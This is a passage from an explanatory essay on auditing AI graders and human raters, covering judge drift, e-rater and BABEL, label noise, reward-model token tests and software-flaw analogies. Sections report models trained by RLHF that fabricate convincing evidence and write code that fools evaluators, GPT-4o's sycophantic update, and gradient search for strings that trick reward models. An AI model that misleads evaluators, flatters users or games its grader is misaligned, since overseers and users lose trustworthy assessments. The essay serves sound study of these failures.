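Larger changes come when a provider replaces a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. All five shifts were too large to be due to chance.

| Change of judge | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
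| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction of the shift varied even within one model family. If a school had corrected for Sonnet 4.5's severity and then upgraded, its students' marks would have fallen by 133 points although their writing was no worse. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, when the provider restricted it as an old model. All the judges ran on Amazon's servers, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in how Amazon ran the models.

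The remedy, which is similar to a seeded script, is to mark the same essays with both versions. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift would take about 100. This works better on a judge than on a person, because a person may remember the essays. A fix therefore lasts if the developer has frozen the grader's weights, but anyone who rents a judge has to keep checking it.

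### Correcting a judge's marks

Sunkavalli also tested some repairs that were not part of the original plan. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human marks but failing marks from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli used 100 essays to estimate the model's average offset from human marks, then subtracted that offset from the model's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, because the correction removed the model's overall severity but not its errors on particular essays.

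A second repair, aimed at halo, was to ask six of the judges to mark each of the five skills in a separate request instead of all five at once. On the same essays, this roughly halved the typical halo and reduced it for five of the six judges, but it required five times as many requests.

Changing a judge's instructions is riskier, because new wording can alter verdicts unrelated to the fault. Yagubyan reworded the instructions for two judges without changing their meaning and tested both on ten pairs of answers. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Developers who reword a rule to fix one error, as OpenAI's policy experts did in content moderation, should therefore rerun the whole set of test answers, including those the judge used to get right.

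### Writers who tried to fool a machine

Unlike these repairs, an older program called e-rater has faced writers who were trying to defeat it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, developed e-rater to predict the mark a human reader would give, using measurable features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. This makes it a distant ancestor of today's reward models.

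Around 2001, ETS invited writing experts to trick e-rater and told them in detail how it worked. They were better at getting marks that were too high than marks that were too low. One repeated the same few paragraphs dozens of times and received the top mark. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical, elaborately worded and meaningless essay. Its essays earned high marks from e-rater and from other companies' scoring software.

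BABEL exploited the scoring software's consistency. Once its makers had found a style that the software overvalued, they could generate new essays in that style automatically. A human reader would need only a few sentences to recognise these essays as nonsense. Because people also mark GRE essays, a nonsense essay would have had to get past a human reader too.

ETS researchers later trained a detector that distinguished BABEL's essays from genuine ones very accurately. This fixed a known fault, but the detector may miss nonsense written in another style, just as a line added to a judge's instructions to catch one trick may miss others. Students adapt to a detector slowly because each takes the exam only a few times, but a policy in training gets a score for every answer it writes and can adjust within a single run.

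### The four tests

| Test | Trained human markers | Language-model judges | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, through seeded scripts and double marking | Yes, and cheaply, though correlation missed severity | Yes, by invited experts and outside critics |
| Reproduced | A marker's general tendency, but not a fresh reading of one script | Mostly, though close calls may flip even at temperature zero | Yes, with as many new examples as BABEL could write |
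| Repaired | Often, by retraining or replacing the marker | Average severity, but not errors about particular essays | Yes, for BABEL's essays |
| Held under optimisation | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown for other kinds of nonsense |

Some consistent errors are obvious from a list of the grader's marks. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 out of 10. Other errors appear only when an auditor changes the right part of the input. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero and measured how well 16 of them agreed with themselves over three to five runs. The most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 but had the strongest position bias of all 21. When it saw every pair of answers in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased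 judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability, and one position won about 62% of the time. An auditor who only reran the comparisons in the same order would have found both judges excellent and missed the bias that swapping the answers revealed.

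## Human preference labels and attempts to improve them

Human inconsistency should be hardest to debug in preference labels for AI answers. Exam boards can test a marker with seeded scripts, whose marks are agreed in advance, but people couldn't agree on a mark for many AI answers. For example, two replies to a request for travel advice may both be reasonable. The raters also form larger and looser groups than exam markers do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which the chip company Nvidia drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

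Two raters may disagree about the same pair of answers, one rater may choose differently on different days, or most raters may make the same mistake. These problems need different remedies. Measuring agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake, because raters who make it agree with one another and their ratings look excellent. Some fixes for disagreement make shared mistakes harder to see.

### How often raters agree

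The usual historical reference point is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who supplied its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree about 50% of the time.

Later datasets mostly report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

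Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. With two equally common verdicts, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can differ greatly. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a model should apply what it knows about a user's preferences, two raters reviewed 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything will agree that often by chance. On a question where both verdicts were common, the same raters agreed 99.25% of the time and their kappa was 0.985.

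Preference datasets often use a weighted kappa to measure agreement between raters, which penalises a clash between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighbouring options. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs of answers, and classifies about 39% of the pairs as having diverging preferences. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for their 40,476 pairs. They credit strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying ratings and of pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. They made these removals before calculating the figure.

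None of these numbers measures whether a rater would repeat a verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied a related weakness by swapping people's recorded preferences, and found that raters often accepted a choice they had never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. AI judges often missed the swap too, and the standard measures of a reward model's quality did not reveal the corrupted labels. Asking a rater to explain last week's verdict is therefore a doubtful way to debug it. The HelpSteer3 raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two as they made it, which at least avoids the delay.

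### Where the disagreement comes from

In a noise audit, several people judge the same items separately, and the auditor measures how much their verdicts differ. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) went further and looked for causes of disagreement. They took a widely used set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic and compared each label with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. For 7% of the pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the human rater, and for another 19%, one to three did.

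In one pair from the first group, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater rejected an answer that suggests a bed and some toys, and chose one that suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs.

The researchers then had three people relabel 160 pairs and explain their verdicts. These raters could also say that both answers were good or both were bad, which the original format did not allow. Where every reward model and most of the new raters rejected the original label, 64% of the errors were plain mistakes. Where the new raters disagreed among themselves, plain mistakes explained only 2% of cases. Different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmful explained 37%, different criteria explained 29%, and matters of taste explained 28%.

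A developer can address most of those causes, for instance by stating the threshold or permitting a tie. The sample was small and the researchers sorted the causes by hand, but the audit gives good reason to think that human inconsistency can be debugged.

Training a reward model also removes some of the noise. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined one trained partly on the same Anthropic data. In 26% of the pairs, it still gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. A separate language model usually sided with the human raters where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after this training (86% of those pairs), but seldom where it had disagreed both times (34%). The likeliest explanation is that many of the disputed labels were slips with no pattern for the reward model to learn, unlike a mistake that most raters share. (Two AI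 systems can also be wrong together, so their agreement doesn't prove that the person erred.)

### Repairs and their measured effects

Developers can catch careless raters with gold questions, which have known answers. They can also show a rater the same pair of answers again some weeks later, in reverse order. If the rater's choice changes, the cause is either noise or a habit of favouring one position. Neither check works if the rater recognises the item. Because gold questions need answers that nobody disputes, they are better at catching inattention than poor judgement.

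*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, gives the fullest before-and-after record. The dataset's predecessor had one rater per answer. For HelpSteer2, at least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt in succession, so that the second score would take account of the first. The researchers and the firm that managed the raters clarified the guidelines as confusions emerged, for example about whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. The firm reviewed each rating at least twice and discarded the work of people it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. The team kept the three closest ratings of each answer, then dropped about 10% of the samples because their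 helpfulness scores were still more than 2 points apart.

| Quality rated | Weighted kappa at first | After the improvements | After the final filter | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.326 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.321 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.259 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.206 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.134 |

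Some of this gain would have appeared even if the raters had not improved. Suppose five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins. At least three verdicts must match, so a developer who keeps the three most similar ones will always report perfect agreement. The effect on HelpSteer2 was weaker, because its scale has five points and most answers had only three raters. Still, the team and the firm excluded about half of the ratings they collected. *Diverging Preferences* gives a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, calculated on about 12,000 pairs, more than the 10,681 that remained after filtering. That figure measures agreement about the gap between two answers' scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it is a reason to be cautious about filtered figures.

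Removing outliers can also remove the person who is right. The Thai examiner who insisted on the decisive section of the law would have looked like an outlier, and filtering them out would have hidden the gap in the marking rules.

A better test of a repair is whether the new ratings train a better grader. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on the old and new datasets and tested both versions on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 88.8%. The new dataset also had answers from stronger models, so the gain can't all be attributed to better rating. By the time of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues no longer considered RewardBench useful for testing the best reward models, partly because the correct maths answers could be identified by their formatting.

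Yeh and colleagues cleaned the Anthropic labels automatically. A model trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original data in up to 77% of comparisons. However, GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and the cleaning method came from an audit by reward models, so both the cleaning and its evaluation relied partly on AI systems.

Rewriting the guidelines may reduce noise but add bias. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required people rating code to check whether it had enough comments. Raters who follow such a rule will agree more often, but a policy trained on their labels may learn to add comments even when they don't help the reader. Two firms supplied raters for that dataset. Raters at one tended to call an answer "better" or "much better", while raters at the other more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first firm trained its raters, openly or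 not, to give stronger verdicts, though the second firm's prompts may simply have been easier.

Another way to improve human labels is to show raters a critique written by an AI, which might point out a possible bug or an unsupported claim for them to check. This could help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss, but if the AI consistently overlooks some kind of error, all the raters could miss it too. The HelpSteer3 raters could search the internet but were not allowed to use language models.

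### Mistakes that most raters share

None of this filtering would remove the regular errors that Yudkowsky describes in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*. He argues that the best predictor of human ratings must also predict the raters' mistakes, because an answer that fools people earns a high rating. Collecting more ratings makes the predictor better at predicting those mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill its human operators. That conclusion depends on how powerful the system is, but the objection about stable targets doesn't require it.

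One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might just lose a little value. The other replies that small errors everywhere would be fine, but that in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want. He gives the example of a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the day but only about 30% of a visitor's memory of it. A policy that designed parks to maximise visitors' ratings afterwards could add a few spectacular moments without shortening the queues.

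If Yudkowsky is right that these errors are regular and easy to describe, an auditor can test for them. The auditor could write pairs of answers that differ only in how confident they sound, show them to a few hundred people and measure the preference for confidence, much as the résumé experiment measured the effect of a name. The regularity of shared human errors would then make them easier to find and to exploit, as it does with an AI judge's errors. The slips in the Anthropic data suggest that raters also make other kinds of errors, but the ones Yudkowsky describes matter most in training.

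### A study of misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to exploit human weaknesses. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

An automatic grader replaced people during training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models based on human ratings. For programming, the grader ran the two simplest tests that came with each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. Thirty-five freelancers then judged reading answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs from before and after training, with ten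 minutes for each. Neither group knew which were which.

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose sharply:

| Task and grader used in training | False-positive rate before | After | Evaluators who made more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
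| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The last column suggests that the evaluators shared a weakness, rather than that a few of them were gullible. Adding raters would have made things worse. If every wrong answer in the first row had the same chance of fooling each evaluator, a majority vote of five evaluators would have accepted about 34% of those answers before training and 77% afterwards.

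On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3%, and its fault was easier to spot.

### The review that found bugs

In December 2025, another group published *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They had meant to build on the study, but noticed that each of their retrained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, though the passages averaged about 5,000, so the policy lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could score an argument only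 on whether it sounded right. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The reviewers then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the grader the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the passage again, accuracy fell, but the policy still didn't trade accuracy for reward. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the newer model or the reasoning step must have mattered too.

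Wen's team replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that a hurried human rater cannot check a long passage either. Both points are fair, but the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice. Training with a grader that has never seen the source is a poor stand-in for ordinary RLHF. The study is still decent evidence that people share weaknesses a policy can exploit, because the reviewers did not repeat or overturn the human evaluations. It is much weaker evidence about how often a policy finds those weaknesses in normal training. The reviewers accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

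The dispute also gives some support to the argument for automatic graders. Outsiders noticed an odd pattern, traced it to particular lines of code, changed them and ran the training again. Nobody could do the same with the 45 evaluators. Wen and colleagues had to let each evaluator see any given question only once, because a second look might have made the person better at judging it, so they needed two different people to compare two answers to the same question.

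Developers cannot restore a human rater to the state they were in before a training course or a bad week. Auditors also cannot test one person on a thousand slightly different versions of a question, because at three minutes each the test would take 50 hours, and the person would guess its purpose long before the end. Auditors can divide the versions among many people, which shows how the group behaves but reveals little about any one rater.

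### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

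OpenAI's automatic tests before release mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

The test on users was very unlikely to catch the problem. It measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use, and the ratings were also part of the new reward. If most people like an answer that agrees with them, agreement will raise both the reward and the test result. The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although they couldn't measure it.

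The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, engineers reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

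Finding the cause was harder than undoing the update. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to what testers notice when using the model.

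The rollback is an example of a fix that developers can apply to software but not to people. OpenAI replaced a faulty model within days, but users presumably liked agreeable answers as much as before. The company still considered thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training on that data will push any later model toward agreeable answers again unless another part of the reward outweighs it.

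### The four tests

| Test | Disagreement between raters | Approval of persuasive wrong answers | Users' liking for agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, by having several people rate the same answers | Yes, because the researchers knew the right answers | Only after release, despite some testers' doubts |
| Reproduced | As a pattern in the group, but nobody can rerun one verdict | The training was rerun, but not the human evaluations | No published experiment isolates the cause |
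| Repaired | Partly, though discarding ratings accounts for some of the gain | In the training set-up, for one version of the reading task | The model, by rollback, but not the users' preference |
| Held under optimisation | Not tested | In one retraining, with no new human evaluations | Unknown |

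## Testing every one-token answer

An AI grader can score hundreds of thousands of answers in an afternoon, far more than human raters can. This lets an auditor test every possible answer instead of a sample, but only when the set is small and clearly defined, such as all answers that are one token long.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every one-token answer on ten openly available reward models. They borrowed the idea from a programmer who argued for testing mathematical functions on every number a computer can store in a common format, since there are only four billion.

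### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Six of the reward models started from versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2. Nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench. The researchers gave every model the same question: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They submitted every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, and sorted the tokens by score. Besides ordinary words, these vocabularies contain word fragments, emoji, spaces and pieces of computer code.

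One developer trained two of the smaller reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code. But the Llama-based model's second-lowest token was "homosexuals", and the Gemma-based model scored "blacks" close to the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups turn up often in the harmful answers that raters reject, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

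The complete list was useful here because an auditor who tested 1,000 Llama tokens at random would have had less than a 1% chance of including "homosexuals", and might not have thought to test it deliberately.

The researchers compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 items, including gravity and sliced bread. The reward models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with each other. A reward model and the visitors therefore put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%, where chance would give 50%. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models' average rank for it was below 6,500th. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but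 one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the visitors were not a representative group and they saw pictures that the reward models did not.

When the question asked for "the best thing ever" instead of "the greatest", the reward models scored answers much the same way, but their scores for "the worst thing ever" were not simply the reverse. Some answers did well on both "best" and "worst", including "depends" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A policy could exploit an answer that scores well whatever the question. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. When the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this held for eight of the ten models on "worst" but only two on "best".

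Even with a complete list of scores, someone still has to find the errors. At two seconds a token, a person would need 71 hours to read one Llama vocabulary, so the researchers read the two ends of each list and used dictionaries of positive and negative words to analyse the rest. They could still miss a bad answer whose score was good but not near the top. It is also hard to say how many of the scores are wrong, because the question has no correct answer.

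### A bias that the raters did not cause

The preference for "freedom" or "love" was part of a pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team asked the ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad ones. They looked at how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with either agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), or communion, meaning relationships ("friends", "love"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher when the question was positive, and this reversed when it was negative.

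The researchers found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma language models, before any reward-model training. They then trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that developer used a training method meant to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's biases too.

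People can disagree about whether freedom is greater than love, but the raters can't be the cause of a systematic difference between two reward models that learned from the same ratings. Christian and colleagues could trace the difference because they could rerun the training with one thing changed, as proponents of AI graders say an auditor should be able to do. Fixing it is harder than those proponents suggest, because the cause lies in the enormous body of text from which the original model learned, and buying more ratings may only reduce the effect.

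### Two tokens and three

If a vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible answers of $n$ tokens. The table shows how long it would take to test them all for one question, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a grader that scores 1,000 answers a second.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time to grade them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| Two tokens | 16 billion | 190 days |
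| Three tokens | 2 quadrillion | 66,000 years |

Faster computers barely help. With a million times the speed, testing every three-token answer would take 24 days, but testing every four-token answer would still take 8,500 years. A short paragraph has about 100 tokens, and the number of possible answers of that length has 511 digits. Most are gibberish, but an auditor can't skip those, because a grader may score some of them highly.

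Christian and colleagues therefore used a guided search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to look for longer answers. It starts from a string such as a row of x's and uses the reward model's internal calculations to estimate which token swaps would change the score most. It then tries some of those swaps and repeats from the result. On the original question, the best single token had scored 4.6 with the small Gemma-based model. The search found "** LIFE.", a single word with a formatting mark and a full stop, which scored 9.4.

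On a version of the question that allowed longer answers, the search found a plainly bad answer that scored 9.7, an ungrammatical string about authentic love ending with "Cheers friend!" Guided search is far better than random testing at finding bad answers with high scores, and researchers have used it against AI judges as well. But it explores only a tiny part of the possible answers, so an auditor who finds no such answers this way cannot conclude that none exist.

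### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling does at least allow an auditor to put a number on what might remain. Suppose a grader makes no errors on $n$ randomly chosen answers. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

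For 10,000 clean tests, this upper bound is 0.03%. In the short training runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), small models produced 256 answers per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 answers per run. An error rate of 0.03% would allow about 23 wrongly graded answers in such a run. To bring that number below one, the auditor would need about 230,000 clean tests, three times the number of answers in the run.

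The calculation also assumes that the policy's answers during training resemble the ones the auditor tested. They do at first, if the auditor samples from the policy, but training then changes the policy. For example, a bad answer that earns full marks might make up one in a million of the policy's answers at the start. The auditor's 10,000 tests would have a 1% chance of including it, and the training run would have about a 7% chance of producing it even if the policy never changed. If the answer does appear and training keeps doubling its share, it will make up more than half of the policy's answers after 19 doublings. The 0.03% bound will no longer apply by then, because it was calculated for the policy before these changes.

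A patch can cause this kind of shift. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers, a common remedy for graders that favour length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty had changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes, by leading training to reinforce confidence instead of length.

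The researchers also proved more generally that a repair that works, one that moves the bias elsewhere and one that makes the grader worse can all get identical test scores on a fixed set of answers. This holds even if the auditor knows the correct grade for every answer, because a repair's effect depends on what the policy writes afterwards. Testing the trained policy's own answers can separate the three cases if the auditor also measures other features, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published works on repairing such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

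### Sparse or dense flaws

Whether patching eventually makes a grader safe depends on how many flaws it has. Security researchers have had the same argument about software. Geer (2015) writes in *The Undiscovered* that removing one of six flaws is a real improvement, but removing one of six thousand makes no detectable difference.

Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), an essay about whether American intelligence agencies should report the flaws they discover or keep them for attacks. If flaws are sparse, each repair takes a weapon away from everyone. If they are dense, the United States and China will mostly find different flaws, so repairing the ones the United States finds protects hardly anybody. Schneier thinks flaws are plentiful but unevenly distributed. Some are much easier to find than others, and tools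 that remove a whole class of easy ones improve security a great deal. He adds that when one person finds a flaw, someone else has probably just found it or soon will. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

Dan Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the ones on the market and have them fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) instead concludes that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in a single program that experts have studied hard, but that there is an enormous amount of code in the world and people keep changing it.

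That middle position fits graders quite well. A developer who freezes one grader and studies it for years may run out of important flaws to fix, but most developers replace their graders often, and each replacement may bring new flaws. The value of a patch also depends on what counts as one flaw. A policy can probably reword a bad answer in countless ways without losing its high score, so bad answers are dense, and patching a single wording would achieve almost nothing. But if those answers belong to a small number of types, as they may, a patch that removes a whole type could help a great deal.

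Geer suggests estimating the number of undiscovered flaws with a method that biologists use to count frogs. They catch some frogs, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch some more and see how many carry a mark. If the first catch is $n_1$, the second is $n_2$ and $m$ of the second catch have marks, the pond holds roughly

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

frogs. An auditor could do the same with two red teams that work separately. Say one team finds 30 flaws in a grader, the other finds 40, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimate is then 200 flaws, of which the teams have found 64. The true number is probably higher, since the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

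### The record of OpenBSD

Software has decades of patches to the same code, a record that AI graders are too new to have. In 2004, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that the available data could not rule out that security holes were being discovered at a constant rate, as they would be if patching made no difference. Two years later, Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority.

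Ozment and Schechter collected 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005, and searched old versions of the code to find when each one was introduced. Eighty-seven were already in the code at the start of that period. These 87 are the best test of whether flaws run out, because later changes to the code could not add to them. Developers repaired 39 of them over the first five releases, 33 over the next five and 15 over the last five. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but it was slow, and the median vulnerability from the original code survived for at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and also found that OpenBSD had become more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

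Reports could also have fallen because fewer people were looking, or because those looking had found everything they knew how to find. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no data on effort or skill. That gap became more important in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw must have entered the code in about 1999, so it was there for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterward.

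According to VentureBeat, an attacker could have used it to crash any server running OpenBSD by sending two packets of data. Human reviewers had missed it, and so had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random or malformed input. The search cost about $20,000, although the particular run that found the flaw cost less than $50. (The larger figure is the fairer one, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.)

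The old flaw in OpenBSD shows that a more capable searcher can still find flaws after another group has found nearly all it can. It doesn't show that OpenBSD is full of flaws, and the earlier decline may have been real. The same could be true of a grader, because a red team that has stopped finding errors has learned something about its own methods, but the next policy may be better at searching than the team was. The developer could also use a stronger model for the audit. That is the most encouraging part of the OpenBSD case for defenders, since Anthropic found the flaw and developers repaired it.

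### Only the flaws a policy can reach

Even if a grader has millions of flaws, few of them may matter to a particular policy. A policy in training can learn only from the answers it writes, so an auditor can ignore any flaw that the policy will never encounter.

Lyu and colleagues give some support for this. They searched 174,760 answers that a small model had written to maths problems for 14 known types of empty or evasive answer, such as a lone bracket or an opening phrase with nothing after it, and found 19 cases. They then trained a policy that had received no examples of these tricks, using a judge that they knew was easy to fool. The policy wrote only 5 such answers out of 76,800 and never learned to exploit the judge during that run.

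An auditor who follows this advice should sample answers from the policy instead of inventing them. This makes the work manageable, but it can easily miss rare tricks. At the rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 10,000 answers has about a one-in-three chance of containing none. The detectors also could detect only the 14 types the researchers had in mind, and a small model in a short run explores less than a large one in a long run.

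The greater difficulty is again that the policy changes. In some of the other runs, where the researchers had deliberately taught the policy a few tricks, the policy first exploited one flaw and later switched to another that had looked too rare to matter before training. The flaws a policy can reach early in training are therefore a poor guide to those it can reach later. Auditors who check only reachable flaws have to repeat the audit on fresh answers as training goes on, and someone has to be ready to stop the run.

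### The four tests

| Test | Reward models' one-token scores | Flaws in OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Every score for the questions asked, though people still had to recognise the errors | Many, but one escaped notice for 27 years |
| Reproduced | Yes, and the difference in values recurred across 54 questions | Yes, since the same flaw affects every copy |
| Repaired | More ratings narrowed the difference in values, but nobody reported a repair for the low scores of minority groups | Yes, one flaw or group of flaws at a time |
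| Held under optimisation | Not tested | Reports of old flaws declined, but a more capable searcher found another |

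## Judges retrained to reject empty answers

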